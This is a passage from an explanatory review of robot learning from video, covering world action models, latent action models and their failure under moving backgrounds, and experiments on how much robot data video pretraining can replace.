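In ordinary training, the video and actions are always equally noisy, but generating actions in a single denoising step requires them to be final while the video is still noisy. Flash addresses this mismatch by training on very noisy video combined with actions at every noise level. On the table-clearing task, the ordinary model made 83% progress with four steps and 52% with one. Flash made 74% progress with one step and cut the time per chunk from 350 to 150 milliseconds. The standard errors are six to ten points, so it isn't clear how much of the original performance Flash loses.

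DreamZero takes 150 milliseconds per chunk, so it can revise its plan about seven times a second. This needs two GB200s, which are among NVIDIA's most powerful data-centre processors, while VLAs can run more than 20 times a second on a consumer graphics card. According to Ye and colleagues, generating only actions would barely speed up a model of this size, because the time depends mainly on the number of steps and the depth of the network.

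DreamZero isn't suited to tasks that require sub-centimetre accuracy, such as putting a key in a lock. Ye and colleagues attribute this partly to their varied training data, which contain few repetitions of any delicate movement. They note that Cosmos Policy, another world action model, has shown promising results with millimetre tolerances, so the limit may not apply to all such models. DreamZero's memory of about six seconds is also a problem in longer tasks such as cooking, where a robot might have no record of whether it has already salted the soup.

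### The open-weight models of autumn 2026

Two companies known for generating images and video released world action models with open weights in autumn 2026. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Action* (2026) describes a model with seven billion parameters that succeeded in 42.9% of attempts on RoboLab-120, a simulated benchmark. Runway's *Praxis-1 Is Now Available* (2026) reports 46.2% for a model with 27 billion parameters. The VLA π0.5 scores 28.0% on this benchmark and DreamZero 25.7%, the reverse of their order in the tests by Ye and colleagues, so predicting video doesn't guarantee an advantage. Pretraining on action data also helps. NVIDIA raised the score of its Cosmos 3 model from 28.1% to 36.8% by starting from a version already trained on actions from several domains. The computing time these models need is falling quickly. A one-step version of FLUX 3 Action scored 38.3% and needed less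 computing time per second of movement than π0.5. There is less evidence from real robots. Runway's *Introducing Praxis-1* (2026) compares pretraining on web video with pretraining on video of teleoperated robots, and reports almost the same error in placing objects after fine-tuning, 16.1 and 16.0 centimetres. That suggests web video can replace robot video in pretraining, though an error of 16 centimetres is too large for many placement tasks. O'Shei (2026), in *Runway bets on video pretraining and open weights for robotics*, relays Runway's account of a warehouse test in which a robot trained on 30 minutes of examples cleared a pile of planks in six of ten attempts.

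## Can a model infer the missing actions from video?

VPT's way of labelling video doesn't work for footage of human hands, because that footage has no correct robot commands. A latent action model instead learns its own labels from the video, in the form of short codes called latent actions.

### Learning the codes

Two networks train together on passive video. The inverse model receives two frames, o and o′, and outputs a code z. It resembles an inverse dynamics model, except that its training data don't include the correct actions. The forward model receives the first frame and the code, and has to rebuild the second frame. Training reduces the error in the rebuilt frame, ô′:

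z = inverse(o, o′)

ô′ = forward(o, z)

loss = ‖ô′ − o′‖²

If the code could hold as much information as a frame, the inverse model could copy the second frame into it. The forward model would then copy that frame back out, and the loss would be zero even though neither network had learned anything about movement. Designers prevent this with a bottleneck, which limits the code to a short list of numbers or to entries from a fixed list called a codebook.

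The first frame already gives the forward model the table, the wall and the cup's starting position, so the most useful thing a small code can contain is what changes after that frame. If only the gripper and the cup it pushes move, "five centimetres to the left" is nearly all the extra information the forward model needs.

### From codes to robot commands

The usual pipeline has three stages:

1. The inverse and forward models train on all the video.
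2. The inverse model assigns a code to every pair of neighbouring frames, and a policy learns to predict the code from the first frame, often with an instruction. Some researchers instead train a world model that predicts the next frame from the current one and the code.
3. A decoder learns to turn codes into commands from a few robot recordings, where each pair of frames has both a code and a known action.

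When the robot is working, the policy chooses a code based on the camera image, and the decoder converts that code into a robot action. For example, the policy might output code 17, which the decoder converts into a movement of five centimetres to the left because the two nearly always went together in the robot recordings.

Early versions of this idea, from 2019, worked only on simple problems. Schmidt and Jiang's LAPO (2023), short for latent action policies, simplified the training and succeeded on a difficult set of video games. LAPA (2024), by Ye, Jang and colleagues, brought the method to robots. Its vision-language model first learned to predict codes, then received a new output layer and trained on robot recordings, so the fine-tuned policy produced robot actions without a separate decoder. Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues (2025) note in *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision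 in the Presence of Distractors* that a LAPA model pretrained only on videos of people outperformed OpenVLA, a VLA pretrained on robot recordings with actions.

### What the code captures

The bottleneck makes the code describe change, but not necessarily change that the action caused. Zhang, Pearce and colleagues (2025), in *What Do Latent Action Models Actually Learn?*, studied this with linear networks, which compute only weighted sums and are simple enough to analyse exactly. In their model, the next frame is the current one plus two kinds of change:

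o′ = o + q + ε

Here q is the change due to the action, and ε is the change due to everything else, such as people walking past or a shaking camera. If these changes are unrelated to what the first frame shows, training is equivalent to principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the directions in which data vary most. A code with d numbers then captures the d directions of greatest variance in q + ε, whatever caused them.

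For example, suppose a frame consists of two numbers, the positions of the gripper and of a person in the background. Between frames, the gripper moves one unit left or right, and the person independently moves three units left or right. The code is a single number, a weighted sum of the two movements.

| What the code contains | Squared error, gripper | Squared error, person | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
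| The gripper's movement | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| The person's movement | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Any mixture of the two movements also gives a loss above 1, so training produces a code that describes the person's movement. The gripper moved left half the time whatever the code's value, so no decoder can recover the gripper's movement from the code, however many labelled recordings it trains on. If the person moved only half a unit, the loss would be 0.25 for a code describing the gripper and 1 for a code describing the person, so training would produce a code for the gripper.

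A two-number code would contain both movements, and a decoder could learn to use only the gripper's. But the policy would still have to predict the person's next step, which is useless for controlling the robot.

Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with eight-dimensional actions and eight-dimensional background movement. When the background movement was half as large as the effect of the actions, the code captured the actions first, and the ideal code size was eight numbers. When it was twice as large, the code captured the background first, and no code size kept the background out. Random noise spread evenly over the image did little harm because it doesn't favour any direction.

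Predictable demonstrators are a problem here, as they are in Lachapelle's proof, because the code contains only the part of the action that can't be predicted from the first frame. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend data with more random, exploratory behaviour. This weakens the method's main attraction, which is the supply of videos of people doing things well.

Real latent action models aren't linear, and objects in real scenes overlap and interact, so changes don't simply add up. The analysis predicts the kind of failure but not its size.

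### Tests with moving backgrounds

Nikulin and colleagues looked for this failure in deep networks. They used four simulated bodies, including a running cheetah and a walking humanoid, and added background videos, a shaking camera and changes in the body's colour as distractors. They had 5,000 recordings of each body. A score of 1 means doing as well as a policy that imitates all of these recordings with their true actions.

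With the distractors, LAPO did worse than a policy that imitated only the few labelled recordings. Nikulin and colleagues then let the inverse model compare frames up to ten steps apart, enlarged the code from 128 numbers to 8,192, replaced pixel prediction with feature prediction, and randomly shifted and rotated the training images. These changes cut the error in recovering the true actions from the codes to about an eighth, but at most doubled the control scores. The larger codes contained much of the background as well as the actions, and the policy had to predict both.

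Using the action labels earlier helped most. The usual pipeline uses them only in the third stage, when the codes are already fixed. Nikulin and colleagues used the same labels in the first stage too, training the inverse model to produce codes from which a linear formula could predict the action. With labels for about 2.5% of the data, or 128 recordings per body, the average score reached 0.44, a little under half of the performance available with every action labelled. They put the average improvement at just over four times.

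These scores are probably too high for all the latent action methods, because Nikulin and colleagues used the true actions to help choose the training settings. In another test, the models pretrained on video of three of the bodies and received labels only for the fourth. Using the labels early still helped, but the final policy was no better than one that imitated the labelled recordings without pretraining on video. This result is less encouraging for robots that learn from people, though that transfer may be easier because a hand and a gripper differ less than a cheetah and a humanoid do.

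### Why the background enters the code

In *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It*, Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026) trace the problem to the task of rebuilding the second frame. If a person has walked into the picture, only the second frame shows them. The forward model never receives that frame, so it can draw the person only if the code contains information about them. They prove that, in the linear case, any code that minimises the loss must contain some information about the new background.

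A latent action code can capture changes in appearance as well as movement. One experiment showed this with LAPA's latent action model and a dataset that redraws robot recordings with a different arm making the same movement. The inverse model received a first frame with the original arm and a second frame with the replacement. The forward model then received that first frame and the resulting code. If the code had described only the movement, the output would have shown the original arm in its new position. Instead, it looked more like the frame with the replacement arm.

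In the analysis by Lee and colleagues, the background's influence depends on how often it changes and how strongly those changes affect the model's visual features. Developers can't control how often the background changes in internet video, but they can choose features that respond less to it, such as those of DINOv2. They can also train the codes to predict something that the background hardly affects, such as the action, or use paired recordings that show the same movement against different backgrounds.

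On BridgeData V2, Lee and colleagues measured how well a linear formula could predict the gripper's change in position from the codes. An error of 1 means the formula predicts no better than always guessing the average.

| Training | Error in predicted movement |
|---|---|
| Standard | 0.42 |
| Paired recordings | 0.36 |
| DINOv2 features | 0.32 |
| Action labels | 0.12 |

All three remedies helped, but none of the codes predicted the gripper's rotation or opening better than guessing the average. A robot needs to control its gripper's opening to pick up a cup. Lee and colleagues trained these models from scratch on a fairly small dataset, so more video might help. In a separate test of controlling a simulated cheetah, the remedies raised the score from 0.05 to between 0.15 and 0.18, which is still very low.

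### Optical flow and segmentation

Optical flow estimates how far and in which direction each part of an image has moved. Existing networks can calculate it for any video without action labels. A latent action model can learn to predict both the second frame and the flow, which discourages codes that describe only colour or lighting. But flow also includes the movement of a passer-by, and a moving camera produces flow across the whole image.

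Segmentation can remove the passer-by. Fechner, Adnan and colleagues (2026), in *Segment to Focus*, present MaskLAM, which uses an existing network, SAM 2.1, to outline the agent in each frame. A person draws a box around the agent in the first frame, and the software tracks it from there. The loss then counts only errors inside the outline:

loss = average over the agent's pixels of (rebuilt pixel − true pixel)²

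Information about the background can no longer lower the loss, so training does not favor including it in the code. In the worked example, the total would no longer include the squared error for the person, and the code would describe the gripper.

Fechner and colleagues compared several methods on the Distracting Control Suite, which Nikulin and colleagues also used in their tests, and on Meta-World tasks with moving backgrounds. A score of 100% means that a method performed as well as the expert that produced the recordings.

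| Method | Distracting Control Suite | Meta-World |
|---|---|---|
| LAPO | 8% | 64% |
| LAOF (optical flow) | 9% | 58% |
| MaskLAM, with SAM 2.1 outlines | 36% | 83% |
| LAOM with action labels in the first stage | 57% | 78% |

LAOM, by Nikulin and colleagues, is an improved version of LAPO. Fechner and colleagues conclude that MaskLAM closes the gap to methods that use action labels, but it does so only on Meta-World. On the Control Suite, the camera shakes and the agent changes colour, and both change pixels inside the agent's outline.

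The outlines don't have to be precise. When Fechner and colleagues shrank or enlarged them by up to three pixels, MaskLAM's codes were still better than those of the other label-free methods. The outline contains the arm but not the cup, which may be a harder problem for manipulation. The networks still see the whole image, but the loss doesn't reward the code for describing what happened to the cup.

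Optical flow made little difference on the Control Suite in these tests and seemed to hurt performance on Meta-World, but it gave the highest score in the cheetah test by Lee and colleagues. It also helped in *LAPT-Scale* (2026), the largest study of human video. Xiang, Liu and colleagues trained a latent action model with and without a flow term and compared the resulting robot policies on a simulated two-arm benchmark. Removing the flow term lowered the success rate from 89.3% to 77.8%, although the model reconstructed frames almost as accurately. The benefit of flow may depend on how a method uses it and on what else is moving in the video.

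### Geometry and extra cameras

Flow describes movement across the image, but a robot also has to move towards and away from the camera. *GeoLAM* (Xie, Tian and colleagues, 2026) trains its codes to predict a teacher network's estimates of how points in the scene move in three dimensions and how surfaces turn. For movement across the image, it subtracts the median displacement, which removes much of the effect of a moving camera.

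On a benchmark that tests how well codes predict robot actions, the teacher reduced GeoLAM's average error from 0.46 to 0.29, compared with 0.97 for LAPA. Xie and colleagues trained GeoLAM's codes entirely on video of people, so the result is good evidence that movement information can carry over from human hands to robot arms.

A second camera can also provide depth information. In *Multi-View Latent Action Pretraining for Cross-Embodiment Robot Learning from Videos*, Hausdörfer, Minzenmay and colleagues (2026) trained the inverse model on synchronised videos of the same scene from two positions. A small network could then predict the robot's actions from the codes 17% more accurately than with one camera. Training on a hundred times more single-camera video still did not fully recover movements towards and away from the camera.

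In simulation, where the videos showed other types of robot arm, pretraining with two cameras raised the policy's success rate by 13.5 percentage points, compared with 6.2 points for one camera. Adding a second camera also helped more than adding video of up to four more robots. On a real robot, where the videos showed human hands, the gain over a policy trained only on robot actions was 20 points. The extra cameras are needed only when pretraining the codes. However, most internet video shows a scene from one position at a time, so this method requires filming new video.

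### Human video alone, or robot video too

Claims about learning from videos of people are easier to judge when the latent action model was trained without any robot video. Robot video may show the target arm, its usual movements and the laboratory table, even with the commands removed.

| Method | Video used to learn the codes | Extra guidance for the codes |
|---|---|---|
| LAPA | people or robots, in separate versions | none |
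| ConLA | people or robots, in separate versions | categories of action |
| GeoLAM | people only | estimated 3D movement |
| LAPT-Scale | people only | optical flow and image features |
| Hausdörfer and colleagues, in simulation | robots | a second camera |

Other methods combine video of people with robot recordings. villa-X learns codes from both and also predicts the robots' states and actions where the recordings include them. CLAP (contrastive latent action pretraining, 2026) learns with latent actions and then grounds them in gripper motions, which also requires robot recordings.

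*ConLA* (Dai, Lan and colleagues, 2026) compared pretraining on human video with pretraining on robot video. The human videos were about 221,000 short clips of people handling everyday objects, and the robot videos were about 60,000 recordings from BridgeData V2. After pretraining, every policy trained on the same 100 simulated robot recordings and attempted each of four tasks 24 times.

| Pretraining | LAPA | ConLA |
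|---|---|---|
| Robot video without actions | 57.3% | 60.4% |
| Human video | 52.1% | 64.6% |

Without pretraining, the same network succeeded in 34.4% of attempts. Pretraining on the robot recordings with their true actions raised this to 63.5%. ConLA, pretrained only on human video, had one more success in 96 attempts. Dai and colleagues present it as the first method using only human video to beat pretraining on robot actions, but the two are effectively tied, which is still a strong result for pretraining without any robot data.

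ConLA still needs labels. Each human clip comes with one of 174 categories, such as picking something up or moving it, and training pulls the codes for clips in the same category closer together. The method also trains on reversed clips, in which the movement runs backwards but the room and objects look the same. This helps it separate movement from appearance. Category labels are much easier to collect than robot commands, but most internet videos don't have them.

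On a real Franka arm, ConLA averaged 48.2% with human video and 36.5% with robot video, while LAPA averaged 32.3% and 31.2%, respectively. These scores include partial credit. The advantage of human video was largest with objects absent from the robot training data, probably because the human clips show a much wider range of objects.

GeoLAM's real-robot evidence comes from one task, placing a bowl on a plate, with 100 training demonstrations. In familiar conditions, GeoLAM succeeded in 19 of 20 trials, the same as Fast-WAM, a similar world action model without latent actions. With a new bowl or a changed background, GeoLAM succeeded in 18 trials and Fast-WAM in 13. The difference is promising, but 20 trials are too few to measure it well.

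### Results with thousands of hours of human video

LAPT-Scale, from the Chinese retailer JD, is a much larger test of whether more human video improves a real robot's performance. Xiang and colleagues trained the latent action model on 23,300 hours of first-person (egocentric) video of people doing tasks. The model represents each action as a code of about 32 numbers, without using a codebook. They then selected 5,100 hours with clearly visible hands and objects, labelled them with codes, and pretrained a VLA to predict the codes.

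Xiang and colleagues next trained the VLA on 250 hours of recordings from the target robot, an AgiBot G1, and then on the individual tasks. They didn't need a separate decoder, because they retrained the part of the network that had predicted codes to output robot actions. They varied only the amount of human video in pretraining, and tested the resulting models on three tasks with 20 trials each.

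| Human video with codes | Successes in 60 trials | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | 55.0% |
| 1,000 hours | 38 | 63.3% |
| 3,000 hours | 48 | 80.0% |
| 5,000 hours | 51 | 85.0% |

The improvement from 1,000 to 5,000 hours is unlikely to be due to chance, though the step from 3,000 to 5,000 added only three successes. Extra computing time doesn't explain the gain either. A policy trained without the human video, but for longer on the robot recordings, succeeded in 53.3% of trials.

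The latent action model always trained on the full 23,300 hours, even for the policy in the 1,000-hour row. The experiment therefore measures the value of labelling more video with good codes, not how much video it takes to learn those codes. Xiang and colleagues filmed more than half of the 5,100 selected hours themselves, and planned that filming partly to match the robot's tasks and camera positions. The gain might be smaller with only YouTube clips.

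Xiang and colleagues also labelled the same videos with hand-tracking software, which estimates hand movements and converts them into approximate actions. A policy trained with 5,000 hours of these labelled videos succeeded in 55.0% of trials, the same as with no human video. They suspect that the tracker often gives plausible but wrong labels when the camera moves or an object hides the hand. With codes from another latent action model, trained mainly to reconstruct pixels, the success rate was 76.7%. The quality of the labels therefore seems to matter as much as the amount of video.

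To examine the codes, Xiang and colleagues gave the forward model the code from one video and the first frame of another. In the three examples they show, the hand moves in the same direction as in the first video, while the room remains the one in the second. This is the opposite of what Lee and colleagues found with LAPA's model, and it suggests that better training can keep much of the scene out of the code, though three chosen examples can't establish how often it does.

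The robot still needs its own recordings. A code may, for example, combine a wrist turn with a step forward because people often do both together, but the robot has to control each joint separately. LAPT-Scale uses 250 hours of robot recordings, about four times as much as V-JEPA 2-AC, plus extra demonstrations for each task.

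## How much robot data is needed, and does the video pretraining cause the gain?

DreamZero adapted to a new robot with 30 minutes of recordings, V-JEPA 2-AC used 62 hours, and LAPT-Scale used 250 hours. These figures are hard to compare because some models had already trained on another robot, or on robot video without the commands.

The table below lists the data used by these systems and four newer ones. *WALA* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy that learns with latent actions. The other three are world action models: NAVA-WAM, from a Meta team's *Native Action-Prior Learning from Videos for World Action Models* (An, Zhang and colleagues, 2026); *ZimaBlue* (2026); and Stanford's *OpenWAM* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026). A separate project by Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) is also called OpenWAM.

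| System | Video of people or from the web | Robot video without actions | Action data from other robots or simulation | Action data from the type of robot tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2-AC | over 1,000,000 hours | – | – | 62 hours |
| DreamZero on the AgiBot | web video, through Wan2.1 | – | – | 500 hours |
| DreamZero on the YAM | web video, through Wan2.1 | – | 500 hours | 30 minutes |
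| LAPT-Scale | 23,300 hours | – | – | 250 hours, plus task demonstrations |
| WALA | 18,300 hours | 6,900 hours, over half simulated | 27,500 simulated demonstrations | 50 to 200 demonstrations for each of four tasks |
| ZimaBlue | web video, through Wan2.2, and 120,000 hours of people and robots | included at left | 6,000 hours, DROID among them | 300 hours |
| NAVA-WAM | web video, through Wan2.2, and 1,054 hours of people and robots | included at left | – | DROID (350 hours) |
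| OpenWAM | web video, through Wan2.2, and 700 hours | 13,900 hours, over half simulated | – | task demonstrations |

Where the last column shows a small number, there is often a larger one to its left, as with DreamZero's 30 minutes. WALA's real-robot policy also started from a version already trained on 50 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot.

The pretraining video varies across papers as much as the action data does. About 95% of the hours of video that Yu and colleagues list for OpenWAM show real or simulated robots, so its pretraining is very different from learning by watching people on YouTube.

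### What WALA's 10% leaves out

WALA's latent action model compares the current frame with four later ones and compresses the changes in image features and estimated depth into a code. Without the later frames, the policy learns to produce similar codes, predict the changes from them, and turn them into robot commands. Only learning the commands requires action labels, so the policy can also train on unlabeled video.

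Liu and colleagues tested this on RoboCasa-GR1-Tabletop, a simulated benchmark with 24 tasks and 1,000 demonstrations of each. With action labels for 10% of the demonstrations, WALA succeeded in 53.9% of attempts. A policy with the same backbone that learned only from actions succeeded in 18.1% of attempts when trained on the same 10% of demonstrations, and 54.2% when trained on all of them.

Liu and colleagues explain in an appendix that the latent action model had already trained on video of all the demonstrations, so the 10% limit applies to the action labels, not the video. The result therefore doesn't show that the other 90% of the robot data was unnecessary. When they also gave the policy the remaining videos, still without labels, success rose by another 13.9 points.

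The experiment therefore shows how well a few action labels work when the developer has plenty of video of the same robot doing the same tasks. Having that much video but few labels is unusual outside a benchmark, because anyone who records a robot can normally also log its commands. Video of people is a more useful substitute, and WALA's real-robot tests, described below, use it.

### Performance with fewer labels

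NAVA-WAM gives a more direct measure of how many labels video can replace. Its video network and action network exchange information. During pretraining, An and colleagues freeze the video network and train the action network to help it restore a noisy future frame. This stage uses no commands, so the action network can reduce the error only by supplying useful information about how the scene changes. It receives the future frame only with noise added, so it can't copy the clean frame.

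This method was compared with three alternatives on RoboTwin 2.0, a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots. All the policies were trained on demonstrations in plain scenes and tested in scenes with different lighting, backgrounds and clutter.

| Pretraining on video | 10 demonstrations per task | 25 per task | 50 per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.5% | 67.6% | 69.7% |
| Visual features | 58.2% | 60.6% | 68.1% |
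| Latent actions | 61.6% | 65.0% | 71.2% |
| NAVA-WAM | 66.5% | 72.0% | 73.6% |

With 25 demonstrations per task, NAVA-WAM did better than every alternative with 50, so pretraining at least halved the labeled data needed to match them. Its advantage over no pretraining shrank from 6.0 points with 10 demonstrations to 3.9 with 50. VPT's gains from more logged play flattened similarly.

In the table, pretraining visual features also did worse than no pretraining at every budget, and latent actions did worse at 25 demonstrations. More video therefore doesn't always help, even when it shows the right kind of activity. The model in the "none" row had also learned from video, since NAVA-WAM builds on Wan2.2, a generator already trained on web video.

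On a real Franka arm, NAVA-WAM succeeded in 14 of 15 trials, DreamZero in 10 and π0.5 in 8. NAVA-WAM and DreamZero differed on only one task, placing a cube to the left of a bowl, where NAVA-WAM succeeded in four of five trials and DreamZero in none. Both succeeded in all ten trials of the other two tasks. This is too little evidence to rank the two models.

### Which recordings help

The number of hours also doesn't show what the robot did during them. Yu and colleagues trained inverse dynamics models for LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks in which an arm moves household objects. They trained one model only on successful demonstrations. For another, they reset the simulator to moments in those demonstrations and tried different commands from there, whether or not the result was useful. Samples collected this way made up 60% of that model's training samples.

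They then froze both models and combined them with video predictors adapted to four new tasks. The model trained only on demonstrations succeeded in 21.5% of attempts, and the one also trained on the alternatives succeeded in 84.0%. On two tasks that involved turning on a stove and placing a frying pan on it, success rose from 0% to 88%. This fits the positivity condition discussed earlier, because skilled operators rarely try the movements that a new task may require.

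When the model also received the instruction and earlier frames, the benefit almost disappeared, with success rising only from 44.5% to 47.0%. Such a model may learn to predict the action from the task instead of the movement, and these predictions stop working when the task changes.

The same data improved predictions in the other direction, from actions to video. Yu and colleagues tested whether a video predicted from a command was closer to that command's true result than to the results of 15 other commands from the same starting point. The model trained on demonstrations passed 21.1% of the time, and one trained on alternatives passed 71.3% of the time. Guessing would succeed about 6% of the time.

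Trying different actions from exactly the same starting state is much harder with a real robot than in a simulator, because a real robot can't undo a spilled drink. But the method doesn't require the starting states to match exactly. Failed or exploratory attempts could serve the same purpose, so developers who keep only successful demonstrations may be discarding useful data.

### Separating video pretraining from everything else

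To find out whether video pretraining causes a gain, researchers would have to train the same network twice on the same robot recordings, once with video pretraining and once without, keeping the training time and tests the same. Comparing published systems can't isolate the effect of pretraining because the systems also differ in size, which made a large difference to DreamZero's results.

Most of the available comparisons measure the value of further video, usually of robots or of people handling objects, rather than the value of web video itself. NAVA-WAM, ZimaBlue and OpenWAM all build on Wan2.2, so even their baselines were pretrained on a great deal of web video.

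OpenWAM's results show how hard it is to separate the causes of the gain. Yu and colleagues trained a copy of Wan2.2 further on 14,640 hours of mostly robot video, then taught the same tasks to this copy and the original. On LIBERO-Long, which contains the longest tasks, the original succeeded 68.4% of the time and the further-trained copy 97.8%.

The second version also differs in predicting from past frames only. The original generator processes a whole clip at once, but a robot has to act before it sees the end, so Yu and colleagues converted the network during pretraining, a change they call causal adaptation. They attribute the 29.4 points to the robot video and this conversion together.

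Other results suggest that the conversion, or some other detail of the training, accounts for much of the gain. *Learning Transferable Dynamics Priors from Action to World Modeling* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cosmos Policy, which started from a general video generator without large-scale robot pretraining, scored 97.6% on the same tasks. The paper also contains a cleaner comparison.

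Huang and colleagues trained one policy network in four ways, each starting from NVIDIA's Cosmos-Predict2 video generator. They trained three of the versions further on the same collection of about 2.2 million robot recordings, then trained all four on the LIBERO tasks. The last column shows results on LIBERO-Plus Spatial, where the camera, lighting, objects and other conditions differ from those in training.

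| Pretraining | LIBERO | LIBERO-Plus Spatial |
|---|---|---|
| General video generator only | 97.0% | 80.2% |
| Robot video with text descriptions | 97.4% | 85.8% |
| Robot video with actions as input | 98.6% | 88.5% |
| Robot video with text, predicting the actions too | 98.8% | 88.6% |

On ordinary LIBERO, the four versions score within two points of each other, but most good policies score close to the maximum there, which leaves little room for a difference to appear. Under changed conditions, robot video without actions added 5.6 points, and labeling the video with the recorded commands added another 2.7.

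Pretraining on robot video with text raised success from 53.2% to 73.1% when the camera position was unfamiliar, but lowered it from 74.1% to 60.7% when the images were noisy.

### Scaling video on a real robot

*ZimaBlue* contains the largest test of video pretraining on a real robot. Four versions of the model received different pretraining and then the same final training on DROID. Each attempted 12 tasks on a Franka arm, without demonstrations of those tasks. In four of the tasks, the researchers added flashing lights, new tablecloths or distracting objects.

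| Data added before the final training | Eight standard tasks | Four disturbed tasks | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 15.0% | 36.1% |
| 6,000 hours of action data from several robots | 57.9% | 22.5% | 46.1% |
| The same, plus 60,000 hours of video | 82.9% | 35.0% | 66.9% |
| The same, plus 120,000 hours of video | 87.9% | 57.5% | 77.8% |

The first 60,000 hours of video raised the average by about 21 points. With 10 attempts at nearly every task, a difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance. The next 60,000 hours helped mainly with the disturbed tasks, where successes rose from 14 to 23 out of 40 attempts. If the attempts are independent, the 95% interval for that increase is about 1 to 44 points, so its size is very uncertain.

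LAPT-Scale showed a similar rise with more human video and ruled out extra training time alone as the cause. ZimaBlue's four versions don't include such a control. ZimaBlue's video also contains footage of robots, including DROID's own recordings, so the model had already been trained on footage of the test arm at work before its final training. Every version with the extra video also had the 6,000 hours of action data, so the results show that video helps when added to a large collection of robot recordings, but not that it can replace one.

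ZimaBlue adds a small, fast network that corrects the robot's movement using new camera images while the large network is still computing. Removing it lowered the average from 77.8% to 63.9%, a difference about as large as the one from the second 60,000 hours. Two systems with different control speeds can therefore score very differently for reasons unrelated to their pretraining.

### Adding video of people

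WALA's real-robot tests come close to the comparison described above, except that the video shows people doing the robot's own tasks in similar scenes. Liu and colleagues filmed this video, trained the policy with and without it, and ran 30 trials of each of four tasks, such as stacking blocks.

| Robot demonstrations per task | Human videos per task | Successes in 120 trials |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 76 |
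| 50 | 150 | 84 |
| 50 | 400 | 89 |
| 200 | 0 | 90 |
| 200 | 400 | 100 |

Here, adding 400 human videos helped about as much as adding 150 robot demonstrations. Either gain from the videos alone could be due to chance, but gains of this size with both amounts of robot data make chance a less likely explanation.

The effect was much larger on three tasks for which the robot had no demonstrations. Adding 150 human videos of each task raised successes from 13 to 47 in 90 trials. Picking up and placing bread went from 9 to 24 successes in 30, while placing two apples on a plate went only from 0 to 8. The policy had learned related movements from other robot tasks, and Liu and colleagues think the videos helped it choose and adapt those movements rather than learn new ones. This is some of the best available evidence that human video can cause an improvement, but the videos matched the tasks closely,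 and random internet clips might help far less.

Human video can also make a model worse. *Learning Transferable World-Action Models from Task-Paired Human Videos* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of pretraining on first-person recordings. In the usual method, the model sees the beginning of a recording and predicts the rest. In the paper's method, called WATCH, the model sees one person do a task and predicts how another person will do it, often in a different place. It therefore has to use the movement, because the scenery is no longer enough to predict what happens.

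They tested both on video of robots that neither had seen. Fréchet video distance measures how far generated videos are from real ones, and lower is better. It was 291 for the original video generator, 1,485 after the usual pretraining and 155 after WATCH. The comparison favours WATCH somewhat, because it also received a reference recording of the task. Even so, the rise from 291 to 1,485 shows that the usual pretraining on human video can damage a generator's ability to predict robot video.

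After training on robot data, WATCH raised success on the MimicDroid benchmark from 40.9% to 68.3% with one video generator and from 59.8% to 77.7% with another. These gains are large, but the human recordings are not passive video, because they include estimated body movements that Park and colleagues use as actions. The 10,000 hours of paired clips also count the same footage repeatedly, since each clip is paired with about ten others.

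### Predicting the future without more video

Some of the benefit credited to video may come from the training task. A policy trained to predict both the command and what its camera will see next gets more feedback from each robot recording than one trained to predict only the command, even without any extra video.

WALA's ablations on the simulated benchmark separate the effect of the prediction task from that of video pretraining. The policy trained only on actions succeeded in 54.2% of attempts. Adding the prediction task, with no pretraining of the latent action model, raised this to 67.8%. Pretraining that model on 25,224 hours of video brought the complete system to 75.2%. About two thirds of the total gain therefore came from predicting the future in the robot's own demonstrations. Both versions, however, used image encoders already trained on large image collections.

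*What Matters for World Modeling in Vision-Language-Action Models?* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested four ways of adding the prediction task to one VLA, such as an extra training loss or a separate network that supplies predicted features to the policy. With the default image features, all four versions beat the original on average, by 0.9 to 1.9 points on LIBERO and 1.1 to 4.4 points on LIBERO-Plus.

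The averages include some losses. Every version gained at least six points with a new camera position, but three of the four did worse than the original policy when the robot started in an unfamiliar pose. Results also depended on which features the model predicted. Predicting features from V-JEPA 2.1, which learned from video, gave the best LIBERO-Plus result with one design and a worse result than the original policy with another. Predicting features from DINOv3, an encoder trained on images, helped with all four designs. Video training gave the encoder no consistent advantage, as in the planning experiments by Alrasheed and colleagues.

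### Does the robot have to imagine the future while it works?

A world action model might benefit from generating video of the future before it acts, or it might only need to be trained on video prediction. Fast-WAM is designed around the second possibility. It learns to predict video along with actions, but generates only actions when it controls the robot.

Fast-WAM, which skips video generation at run time, averages 91.8% on RoboTwin 2.0, close to the 92.2% of LingBot-VA, which generates video first. The gap is much wider on LIBERO-Plus, where Fast-WAM scores 51.5% and LingBot-VA scores 69.5%, according to the scores collected in *ZimaBlue*. But NAVA-WAM also skips video generation at run time and reaches 83.5% on that benchmark, so Fast-WAM's low score probably has another cause.

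OpenWAM allows a more controlled test because Yu and colleagues can change the order of prediction while keeping the network and data the same. The version that generated video before choosing actions averaged 98.6% on LIBERO, and a version whose actions couldn't draw on the predicted video averaged 98.0%. The difference is close to zero, but scores this near 100% leave little room for a larger one.

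Success rates may miss part of the effect, because they don't penalize a household robot for knocking over a glass while completing its task. *Beyond Task Success* (Mai, Zhu and Do, 2026) measured how seven policies moved objects in LIBERO, including objects irrelevant to the task. Cosmos Policy, which predicts the future as it works, succeeded in 98.0% of attempts, and the VLA π0.5 in 96.6%. Yet irrelevant objects travelled about 40 times as far on average under π0.5.

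Mai and colleagues conclude that predicting the future at run time improves a robot's awareness of its surroundings. Fast-WAM fits this explanation because it stops predicting after training and disturbed other objects nearly as much as π0.5. VLA-JEPA doesn't fit, because it also stops predicting after training but disturbed other objects only about a twentieth as much as π0.5. The seven policies also differ in their networks and training data, and either difference could explain the contrast as well as run-time prediction does.

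## What breaks when the camera, robot, scene or task changes?

A robot that learns from video faces two kinds of distribution shift, meaning differences between its training data and the situations it meets in use. Web footage looks different from what a robot's cameras record, and the robot recordings come from different rooms, camera positions and tasks than the robot later meets. More video can narrow the first gap. The second is harder to close, because only the robot recordings show what the robot's commands do.

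### From web video to robot video

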